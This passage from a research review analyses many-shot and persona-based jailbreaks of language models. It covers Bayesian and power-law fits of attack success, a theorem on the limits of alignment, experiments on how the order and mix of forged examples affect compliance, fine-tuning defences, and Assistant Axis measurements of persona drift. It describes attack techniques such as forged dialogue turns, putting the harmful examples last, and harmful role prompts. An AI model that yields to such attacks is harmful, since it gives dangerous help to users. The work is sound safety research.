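p(n) = w(n) · P⁺ + (1 − w(n)) · P⁻

P⁺ is the probability of the harmful response if the model is fully committed to the harmful task, and P⁻ is its probability otherwise. The weight w(n) is the posterior probability of the harmful task after n examples. Its log odds start at the log prior odds, and each example adds s · log(P⁺/P⁻), where s is a fitted efficiency. Evidence therefore grows in proportion to n, without the discount that Bigelow and colleagues use. As w(n) approaches 1, p(n) approaches P⁺, so training could also limit harm by making the model bad at the harmful task even when fully committed to it.

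The researchers first fitted the formula to small models they had trained from scratch on artificial sequences with a known prior. When they fitted the full curve, the Bayesian formula and the power law did about equally well, with average errors of 2.8% and 2.7%. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian error was 4.9% and the power law's was 6.2%. This advantage mostly disappeared when they fitted more of the curve. With the first 10%, the power law was already more accurate for the three largest of the five models.

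On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. None of the formulas described the jailbreak data well, with errors ranging from about 19% to more than 100%. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

They then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, which Meta had post-trained as an assistant. For three malevolent traits and a set of harmful requests, Instruct had a lower prior on the harmful behaviour. But with enough examples, the posterior rose to nearly 1 in both versions. The researchers conclude that alignment reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learns it in context. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that safety training raised the intercept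 of the many-shot curve but left its slope much the same.

The paper's own estimates only partly support this conclusion. The fitted efficiency s was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in Instruct on the three traits, but 2.3 times higher on the harmful requests. For those requests, P⁺ also fell, from 85% in the base model to 39% in Instruct. Here the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed phrase that might open a compliant answer, so a lower P⁺ may just mean that Instruct would open its answer differently. In a fit, a change in one constant can also be partly offset by changes in the others, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The data support the claim that post-training lowered the prior and did not stop the harmful task from eventually prevailing, but they do not show that it left everything else unchanged.

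The experiments on small models suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how much is done. A little fine-tuning on one favoured kind of sequence sharply lowered the prior on the others, but the models could still produce them once examples had made the task clear. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that ability too, though larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. If real assistants behave similarly, a training method that changes only the prior when developers use it lightly might do more when they use it heavily.

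### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions no finite amount of safety training is enough. They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour, and write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

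P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight w is above zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β in log odds on average, however long the text already is.

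Then for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs only about

(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The proof is the log-odds argument again. An attacker writes text that P₋ would write, each sentence adds at least β on average, and the sum eventually outweighs log(1/w). From experiments on Llama models, the researchers estimate that log(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log(1/w) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Squaring w, which takes it from about 2 in a billion to 4 in a billion billion, adds only two sentences.

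The theorem extends to real conversations under further assumptions. While the model still behaves well, its own replies are evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. An attacker who forges a dialogue avoids this by writing both sides. The same reasoning suggests that a model's good replies should help keep its behavior stable in a long ordinary conversation, and that a first lapse should make the next one more likely.

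### Whether the assumptions hold

Wolf and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that any alignment process is unsafe if it reduces an undesired behaviour without removing it altogether. But their theorem requires more than some chance of the behaviour occurring. If a model produced a harmful sentence at random once in a million, whatever the prompt, no prompt would make harm more likely. The theorem does not apply to such a model, because it has no component that reliably behaves badly from one sentence to the next. Real models differ from this one in that examples do affect them. However, the theorem's second assumption requires a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, and whether any real model has one is an open question.

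The researchers could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to make disagreeable statements and used it as P₋, with the original chat model as P₊. The two stayed distinguishable, with β at about 20, but the researchers had chosen a text format in which the original model would resist the disagreeable text. When they laid out the same kind of text as dialogue turns, the original model began to imitate it after about three sentences, close to what their formula predicted. The experiments therefore show that a few well-chosen sentences can change how a chat model talks, but they do not establish that the model contains good and bad components that stay distinct.

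The third assumption is stricter than it needs to be. In an appendix, the researchers let the evidence per sentence shrink as a power of the text's length, and the total still grows without limit as long as the power is below 1. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the same form of discount to Llama. If the power were greater than 1, the total would stay finite, and no amount of text could overcome a strong enough prior. Telling these cases apart requires measurements over a very wide range of lengths, and 128 examples are too few.

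The theorem also applies only to models with frozen weights, and it allows prompts of any length. Wolf and colleagues accept that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, and recommend methods that control a model while it runs, such as steering.

### How evidence could stop accumulating

Training probably cannot reduce a persona's prior to exactly zero. It can make the persona extremely unlikely, but no test can distinguish that from impossible. Zhang and colleagues assume that alignment never removes the harmful persona entirely. A limit on the total evidence is more plausible and could arise in a simple way.

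Suppose the model assigns probability f to a user having made up the whole transcript, given that the real assistant has persona A, and that made-up transcripts look just like genuine ones from H. Then the examples are at least f times as likely under A as under H, so the likelihood ratio in favor of H can never exceed 1/f, however many examples the prompt contains. If f is 1%, the examples add at most log 100, or 4.6, to the log odds. With b = −8, the log odds never rise above −3.4, and the probability of the harmful persona never exceeds about 3%.

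This is a precise version of the hope that a model with a stable character will treat fake exchanges as someone else's behavior. Training must teach the model both to suspect forgery and to keep behaving as A when it does. None of the four papers tests for such a limit. Anthropic's experiment with swapped speaker labels suggests that models may not suspect forgery by default.

A firm character could also make the problem worse. If the ordinary assistant would almost never help with a harmful request, then a transcript in which the assistant does help is very strong evidence that it is a different assistant. Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this effect when they estimated β to be about five times larger for the chat model than for its pretrained version. They suggest that training with human feedback may lower the prior on bad behaviour while making bad examples more informative. In the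 square-root example, lowering b from −8 to −12 delays the flip from 64 shots to 144. If the same training also doubled g, the flip would come at 36 shots, earlier than the original 64.

### Prior, weight of evidence, or both

The theory therefore does not predict whether character training helps against many-shot attacks. Character training could lower b, lower g, raise g, or limit the total evidence, and the formulas allow every combination. The result from Arora and colleagues does not answer the question either, because they compared a base model with an assistant. They did not compare an assistant trained mainly through character with one trained mainly through refusals.

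A test at a single prompt length is not enough to compare the safety of two models. A model with b = −8 and g = 1 and one with b = −12 and g = 1.5 both have a 50% chance of giving the harmful answer at 64 shots, so an evaluator who tested only that length would call them equally safe. At 16 shots, the first gives the harmful answer 1.8% of the time and the second 0.2%. At 144 shots, the second gives it more often, although both rates are above 98%.

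Even a complete curve might not show why a model resists, because these formulas have no separate term for a learned refusal. If the final question triggers a refusal whichever persona the model is playing, the effect appears as a lower P⁺. If the question instead makes a refusing persona more likely, it appears as a lower b, as it would for a model with a firmer character. To tell a learned refusal from a firmer character, researchers would have to look inside the network or test the model on conversations that give it nothing to refuse.

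## What later many-shot experiments found

The Bayesian formulas treat each harmful example as evidence but don't specify what it is evidence of. A forged dialogue might teach a model that the assistant answers anything, or only that it answers harmful questions. Dai and Patel separated these possibilities by mixing harmful examples with ones in which the assistant helps with something harmless. Among the recent models they tested, one barely responded to the attack and another complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

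### Three hypotheses and four models

Under the total-count hypothesis, only the total number of helpful answers matters, so an answer about gardening has as much effect as one about fraud. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the number of harmful examples matters, because a model that already helps with gardening learns nothing new from another gardening example. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter, though not equally, and harmless examples could either strengthen the attack (amplification) or weaken it (dilution).

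The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt held between 4 and 128 examples, written as earlier turns of the conversation instead of inside one long message. The harmless examples normally came first. Each prompt ended with one of 1,404 harmful queries, and each model answered every query twice, with a different random set of examples each time.

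The total-count hypothesis failed. With the number of examples fixed, Llama, Gemma and OLMo generally complied more often as the harmful share rose. GPT-OSS-20B moved so little that the difference was clear mainly in the longer prompts. To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples (H) at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones (B), and fitted

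log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ · log(H + 1) + β₂ · log(B + 1)

If only harmful examples matter, β₂ should be zero. A negative value means dilution and a positive one means amplification.

| Model | Complied with no examples | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | Not significant |
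| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | Slight amplification |

According to the formula, 32 harmless examples multiply the odds of complying by 33 to the power β₂. This factor is about 0.54 for Llama and 0.50 for Gemma, so a model that would have complied half the time complies about a third of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B the factor is 1.12, which would raise a compliance rate of 10% to 11%.

Dilution could reverse the attack's effect. When 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than it did with no examples.

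All these figures count replies that are not refusals, which is a looser standard than harm. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, checked only for refusals, so a vague or useless answer counted as compliance. That may be why Llama "complied" with a third of the queries before seeing any examples. Ackerman and Panickssery had two large models judge whether the same Llama's replies were appropriate. With no examples in the prompt, the two judges rated 5% and 8% of its replies to one set of harmful requests as inappropriate. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that judges can use different definitions of success, or share a definition and make different errors. A constant bias in the judge would not produce the trends above, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often these models gave dangerous help.

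### Is it the persona?

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples lead Llama and Gemma to infer a "helpful and harmless" persona, which then refuses the harmful question. Their results give this some support. They repeated the comparison with three kinds of harmless example: general chat, innocent questions that sound dangerous, and harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept the original sentence structure. The trends were the same, so neither the topic nor the style of the examples explains them. Llama also fell below its starting rate, which suggests that harmless examples do more than take up room in the prompt.

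However, the simplest persona theory does not predict dilution. In the two-persona formula, an example shifts the odds only if one persona is more likely than the other to produce it. A persona that complies with everything would answer a gardening question just as the ordinary assistant would, so harmless examples should have no effect, as the harmful-count hypothesis holds. To explain dilution, the theory needs a further assumption. Perhaps the model predicts that a harmful persona would answer innocent questions differently. Or perhaps its predictions depend on the whole conversation, and a run of innocent requests makes this look less like a transcript in which users can ask for anything and get it. The second possibility concerns the user at least as much as the assistant. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, because the assistant complied in every example.

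Dilution might also work without a persona. If some part of the network averages a signal over all the examples, as in the mechanism Anthropic proposed for its power law, harmless examples lower that average. Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples shift a model's internal representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal, and harmless ones may simply dilute that shift. This account explains a weaker attack more easily than a model that refuses more than it did at the start.

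Length is another possible cause, because adding harmless examples also made the prompts longer. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that context length mattered more than the number, topic or harmfulness of the examples. In the main set-up, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Over the range where success fell, adding any kind of text might lower it, which could be mistaken for dilution by harmless examples. Repeating Dai and Patel's experiment with neutral filler instead of harmless examples would test this.

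The same study also directly challenges the persona reading. In Llama models, attacks succeeded more often with harmless examples than with harmful ones at every context length. Kim and colleagues also compared the 8B model before and after Meta's instruction tuning. Tuning made it more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones, the opposite of what one would expect if harmless examples called up a well-behaved assistant.

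The two experiments differ in ways that may account for the conflict. Kim and colleagues used only 50 test questions, all of which the models had refused without examples. They also opened the prompts in their main experiments with a malicious instruction, after which even an innocent answer could suggest that the assistant had accepted that instruction. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly kept refusing until the context was nearly full. The effect of a harmless example therefore seems likely to depend heavily on what surrounds it. The persona reading may be right for Llama and Gemma in Dai and Patel's set-up, but their data do not favour it over the alternatives, and it does not explain why OLMo showed no dilution.

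### What preference training changed

The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints of OLMo from successive stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when the model's response to harmless examples developed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, meaning 32 harmless examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer significantly different from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged, at −0.012.

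After supervised fine-tuning alone, OLMo became more willing to help with harmful requests when the prompt contained enough examples of helpful answers, even harmless ones. Preference training removed the effect of the harmless examples, but the finished model still complied more often as the share of harmful ones rose.

This result bears on whether training can change how much weight a model gives to evidence, as well as its prior. Here the DPO stage, an ordinary part of post-training, changed the weight of one kind of evidence. Anthropic's 2024 training runs did not achieve this, though they involved harmful examples and this result involves harmless ones. The change was seen in only one model, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new method, so the method may not be the cause. The comparison also did not test character training itself.

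### Order and imitation

Harmful examples were most effective when they came just before the final question. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle was about as ineffective as putting them first. These results conflict with the simple formula, which is based on the assumption that examples are independent pieces of evidence about a persona, so their order should make no difference.

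The effect of order was largest in Gemma when only 16 of the 64 examples were harmful. It complied with 51.1% of queries when the harmful examples came last and 22% to 32% in the other orders, not far from its rate with no examples. With 48 harmful examples, it complied with 68.3% of queries when they came last and 72.5% when the two kinds alternated. If a model had inferred a stable character for itself from the whole conversation, its compliance should not depend this much on the last few turns.

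Dai and Patel also tested whether models that copy the style of the examples copy their behavior too. They began every example answer with a fixed phrase, either a neutral label ("Answer:") or a cheerful offer to help. Llama often copied the phrase even when it refused, doing so in 86.9% of refusals when the phrase was the neutral label and 51.5% when it was the offer. Gemma opened 52.1% of its compliant replies with the offer but only 0.1% of its refusals.

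The researchers infer that refusal works differently in the two models. They argue that in Gemma, a decision to refuse overrides everything the model has picked up from the examples, while in Llama, whether to refuse and how to format the answer are separate decisions. The evidence about Gemma is weaker than those percentages suggest. Gemma rarely copied the neutral label at all, so the argument depends on the offer to help. A refusal that opens with such an offer contradicts itself, and a model might avoid that contradiction without any special override.

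The Llama result is more solid, and it counts against the idea that a many-shot attack is only surface imitation. When 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Llama copied the label almost every time but complied less often than with an empty prompt. It had clearly picked up the labelling pattern from the examples without picking up the harmful behavior.

The offer to help also had its own effect, raising compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma may treat the phrase as a warning sign.

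### Why GPT-OSS-20B resisted

GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing in every variation, and changing the order of the examples moved its compliance rate by only one or two percentage points. It refused even though the example answers probably sounded much like its own, since they came from a copy of GPT-OSS-20B that had been altered to stop it refusing.

Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained the model specifically against many-shot attacks. The account of safety training in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions no such training. It lists three other measures:

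- OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity.
- It used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The aims were to make the model refuse a wide range of requests and resist jailbreaks.
- It taught the model an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank the developer's, which in turn outrank the user's. Earlier assistant messages rank lower still.

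The hierarchy gives forged assistant turns very little authority, which could make it a defence, but GPT-OSS-20B is not especially good at following it. In one test, users tried to make the model say a phrase that its system message restricted. It withheld the phrase 63.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

Reasoning is a better candidate. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran many-shot attacks on OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which the company had not trained to resist them. On harmful requests the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense. In a separate test, they used the examples to try to make the model give wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Longer prompts made this attack stronger, but at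 any given length its success rate fell towards zero as the model spent more time reasoning.

A model that reasons before it answers can use that reasoning to recall what its policies require. The forged turns give it a pattern only for the answer, not for the reasoning before it. This would explain GPT-OSS-20B's resistance quite well, since OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to those it used for its reasoning model o3.

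However, more reasoning did not clearly help against the harmful requests themselves. Zaremba and colleagues put this down to frequent ambiguity about whether a reply broke the rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it may amplify good safety training more than it replaces it.

GPT-OSS showed this resistance without a carefully built character. OpenAI describes the model's personality as similar to ChatGPT's and treats that as a by-product of similar reinforcement learning. The model usually met harmful queries with a standard refusal, which looks much more like a learned response than the judgement of a distinctive persona. It is a good counterexample to the claim that a model needs a firmly anchored identity to resist many-shot attacks, at least up to 128 examples, though such an identity might still help.

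### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to change the exponent itself by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or staying polite, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Half of the attacks formatted the forged dialogue with the model's real markers for user and assistant turns, while the other half used made-up markers inside a single user message.

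The made-up markers matter because a company that hosts a model can strip the real ones from users' input, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. This second defence is called input sanitisation. The table compares the defences on two sets of requests related to the training data (set 1 and the insults) and two from other sources. The first three columns give the percentage of replies that two AI judges found appropriate after the longest attacks, which used 28 examples for set 3 and 48 for the others. The last two give the change in the logarithm of the NLL each time the number of examples doubles. A negative number means that adding examples weakens the model's resistance.

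| Test set | Untuned | Sanitised | Fine-tuned | Slope, sanitised | Slope, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | −0.013 | +0.001 |

Fine-tuning did change the exponent. On three of the four sets, the slope after fine-tuning was slightly positive, so further harmful examples made the harmful reply a little less likely. Only the first set still showed erosion. Sanitisation also flattened the curve on the harmful requests but did not flatten it on insults. As in Anthropic's experiments, politeness was much easier to break than refusal.

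Training against the attack did not make the model worse at learning from its prompt. It did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But the training did change the assistant's style, though not necessarily its values, and in ordinary conversation the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

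Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to the made-up markers, without which the training did not generalise. But their training attacks were also far longer than Anthropic's. Anthropic had tested its model on attacks longer than those in its training, while their tests stopped at 48 examples, within the range their model had trained on. A curve that is flat in their tests may therefore still fall with longer attacks.

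The researchers project that the attack would work again for the first set at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They find this somewhat reassuring because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token prompt would fit easily.

Meta's earlier experience is another reason not to generalise too quickly. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had already fine-tuned its models to behave well after bad examples, which effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 of them. Its published results were for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave inappropriate replies to nearly half of the first set after 48 examples. Either the training worked less well in the small model, or it did not carry over to other researchers' prompts.

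Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to make the model treat forged turns as somebody else's words by adjusting its activations along a direction they had previously linked to recognising its own writing. Every version either had too little effect or disrupted the model's normal use of its context. Combining such directions with fine-tuning did no better than fine-tuning alone. This is weak evidence against the idea that a sense of its own identity could protect a model, because they tested one small model, which may have only a crude sense of which text is its own.

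### The strongest models of late 2026

Developers have reported improvements in their newest models, mostly against attacks other than many-shot jailbreaking. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", and credits new training techniques. In OpenAI's tests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

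None of these experiments measured the same attack at increasing prompt lengths, so their results can't be used to estimate an intercept or an exponent. Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, was still highly susceptible, but GPT-OSS-20B was not, despite being a fairly small open model.

Multi-turn tests suggest that how a model handles single requests is a poor guide to how it behaves in a longer exchange. Cisco found that single-turn attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 (24.68%) as against Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%).

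## Persona drift measured in activations

Counting harmful replies reveals a change in a model only after it has started to misbehave. To find an earlier sign, Lu and colleagues looked at the network's internal activations. In a January 2026 paper, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they built the Assistant Axis and tracked models' positions along it during conversations. Their main conclusion, that training ties these models only loosely to the assistant character, holds up fairly well. But their data also suggest that a model's position depends more on the user's latest request than on how far the conversation has already moved it.

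### From persona vectors to the Assistant Axis

The method grew out of persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2025. Developers can use these vectors to steer a model, monitor a trait such as sycophancy, or detect that fine-tuning has changed a model's character. Chen's group also proposed preventative steering, which applies a vector during fine-tuning to keep an unwanted trait from developing. The audit *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that this only partly suppressed the traits, and that persona vectors may overlap with the mechanism for refusal. The overlap mostly made the tested models safer, but a sycophancy vector in a Llama model was an exception.

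A persona vector describes one trait, whereas Lu and colleagues wanted to map whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 human and non-human roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer differently. They also collected 1,200 responses from the default assistant to the same questions, using either no system prompt or a bland one such as "Respond as yourself". They did this with three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

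A second model judged whether each response was fully in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the responses that passed, which gave one vector per role, and then calculated

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

They repeated this at every layer and did most of their analysis at the middle one. To place a new reply on the axis, they averaged its activations and measured how far that average extends along the axis. This number is the projection, and a higher one means a more assistant-like reply.

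Any two sets of texts would produce a difference of this kind, so the formula alone does not show that the axis matters much in the model. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers applied it to the role vectors without using the assistant's position. The first component ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. The cosine similarity between this component and the Assistant Axis, which would be 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

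However, the first component depends on which roles the researchers include. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles ranging from small-scale to large-scale, and its first component followed that range instead, with the default assistant somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues also found that the first component did not pick out the assistant in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, so they recommend the difference of means. It is safer to call the Assistant Axis one meaningful direction among several than the main dimension of a model's character. Together, the persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and wording.

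The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma, each role's vector was nearly identical to the one from the finished model. This evidence is limited because the base model was only reading text that the finished model had written. A steering test is more convincing. When the researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant end, the models completed openings such as "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious ones. This fits the view that post-training selects and refines a character that the base model could already play.

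### Steering and persona-based jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects how finished models behave by giving them 50 roles close to the assistant's own, such as lawyer or debugger, and asking questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, the models often played the role while still identifying as an AI. Steering them away from the assistant made them more likely to lose that identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, claiming in the role of an economist to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma usually adopted non-human characters, and Llama adopted human and non-human ones about equally often. When steered further, Gemma and Llama began to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role.

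Persona-based jailbreaks exploit this flexibility by telling a model to play someone who would willingly help with harm. The researchers tested 1,100 pairs of personas and questions from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. These attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the personas, the models gave harmful answers to the questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

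That gap somewhat overstates how much the personas weakened the model's refusals, because some of the questions are harmless on their own. For example, a question about good ways to reduce overhead costs becomes a request for help with tax evasion only when the model is playing a tax evader. The low rate without personas is therefore partly due to harmless questions rather than refusals. Still, many of the questions are harmful in themselves, and a single system prompt was enough to get answers to most of the set.

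Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and in most cases the model still replied but gave a harmless answer. When Llama was playing an eco-extremist, for example, it suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Other harmless replies were less reassuring. Qwen, playing the head of a trafficking ring, answered a question about choosing victims with bland advice on recruiting staff, and even mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable. It had moved back towards an assistant's manner but showed no sign of recognising what the question was about.

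### Conversations with simulated users

The drift experiments covered coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four subjects, the researchers wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, for a total of 100 conversations. Another language model played the user for up to 15 turns. They ran the whole set with each of three simulated users (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the result would not depend on one model's habits. The tested model had no system prompt and treated the other model as an ordinary user.

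The models stayed close to the assistant end throughout coding conversations, though *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models drift in long coding sessions. Writing conversations were mostly stable too, but Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. All three models ended up much further from the assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Philosophy had the largest effect on Llama.

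The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning. Replies stayed near the assistant end when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. They were furthest from it when users confided something painful, asked for writing in a distinctive voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. Some of the users who pressed hardest accused the model of hiding behind stock answers about its training.

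These results show that such conversations can shift a model's persona, but not how often this happens with real users. The simulated users were told that the purpose of the conversation was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model, and that they should keep their messages short and avoid politeness. One philosophical profile described a media artist who encourages ideas to grow in impossible directions. People who checked the transcripts found them natural enough, but an unusually provocative user could also produce a natural transcript. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the study with human participants.

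### The latest message matters most

Lu and colleagues tested what makes a model drift from its character. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent the messages' meaning, then used these numbers to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis and how far it would move from the previous reply.

The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted its movement poorly, with an R² of 0.10. The results look more like a model that takes up a new position to suit each message than one that each unsettling message pushes a bit further out. In the second case, the message should have predicted the size of the push.

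A simple calculation shows that such a model could produce both numbers. Suppose a reply's position depends only on the latest message and some random noise. Let s be the share of the variation in position that the message accounts for, and let c be the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages, which will be positive because people tend to stay on a subject. The share of the variation in movement that the latest message accounts for is then

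s(1 − c)² / (2(1 − sc))

With s = 0.65 and c = 0.5, this comes to 0.12, close to the 0.10 in the experiment. The share is low because the movement between two replies also depends on the previous message and on the noise in both replies. This imaginary model has no memory of earlier turns, but its replies would move steadily away from the assistant end if the conversation kept getting more emotional.

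In the actual models, position surely depends partly on earlier messages as well as the latest one. The regressions combined all four subjects, so much of the high R² may reflect the difference between a message about code and one about grief. As Lu and colleagues point out, a user's latest message also depends on everything said before it. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation, researchers could end many different conversations with the same message and see whether the model's position still varies.

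Another result is consistent with the regressions. When the researchers measured position along the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations started low rather than sinking, and writing conversations occasionally started low and then moved back towards the assistant. Anthropic's summary of the study, by contrast, describes models as drifting steadily away from the assistant in therapy and philosophy conversations.

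Models may also differ in how quickly they drift. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of a small Gemma model into thousands of narrow features and found two that are active when the model is immersed in a character or a story. One was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant replies, but in up to 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. In longer conversations, Gemma switched into this immersed state at once, while a small Llama model entered it gradually over several turns.

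What anchoring would have to achieve depends on whether drift accumulates over a conversation or the model mainly responds to the latest message. If drift accumulates, a developer could limit it by keeping conversations short or restarting them. If the model mainly responds to the latest message, a conversation with someone in distress is risky from the first turn until the subject changes. Changing the subject should help, and requests for practical explanations did return a model to its assistant persona in one of the researchers' test conversations. Dai and Patel's many-shot results showed a similar sensitivity to recent text, since harmful examples worked best just before the final question.

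### From position to harmful answers

To test whether position predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, which produced 2,750 different openings. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. They then compared the position of the first reply with the share of harmful answers that followed.

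The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. First replies close to the assistant end very rarely led to harmful second replies. When the first reply was far from that end, the outcome depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

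So the axis measures how far a model is from one well-behaved character, not how badly it behaves. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. It therefore matters a great deal which character a model drifts towards, and the axis alone does not show this.

The experiment also leaves the cause of the harmful answer uncertain. The instruction to play a demon was still in the context window when the harmful question arrived, so it could have caused both the distant position and the harmful answer. And all of these distant positions came from assigned roles. A model that moved just as far while comforting a distressed user may be no more likely to explain how to run a ransomware attack, though it might fail that user in other ways.

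A role may not fully replace the assistant. Danilov and colleagues found that roleplay characters keep many of the features the researchers associate with the assistant, while characters in stories the model narrates mostly lack them. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active almost every time in the default assistant and in all four characters tested, which included a dog and a factory robot. This suggests that a drifted model is often still an assistant, with another character added. That could help explain why a distant position does not always lead to harm. However, the models were small and the replies were only 50 tokens long.

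### Activation capping

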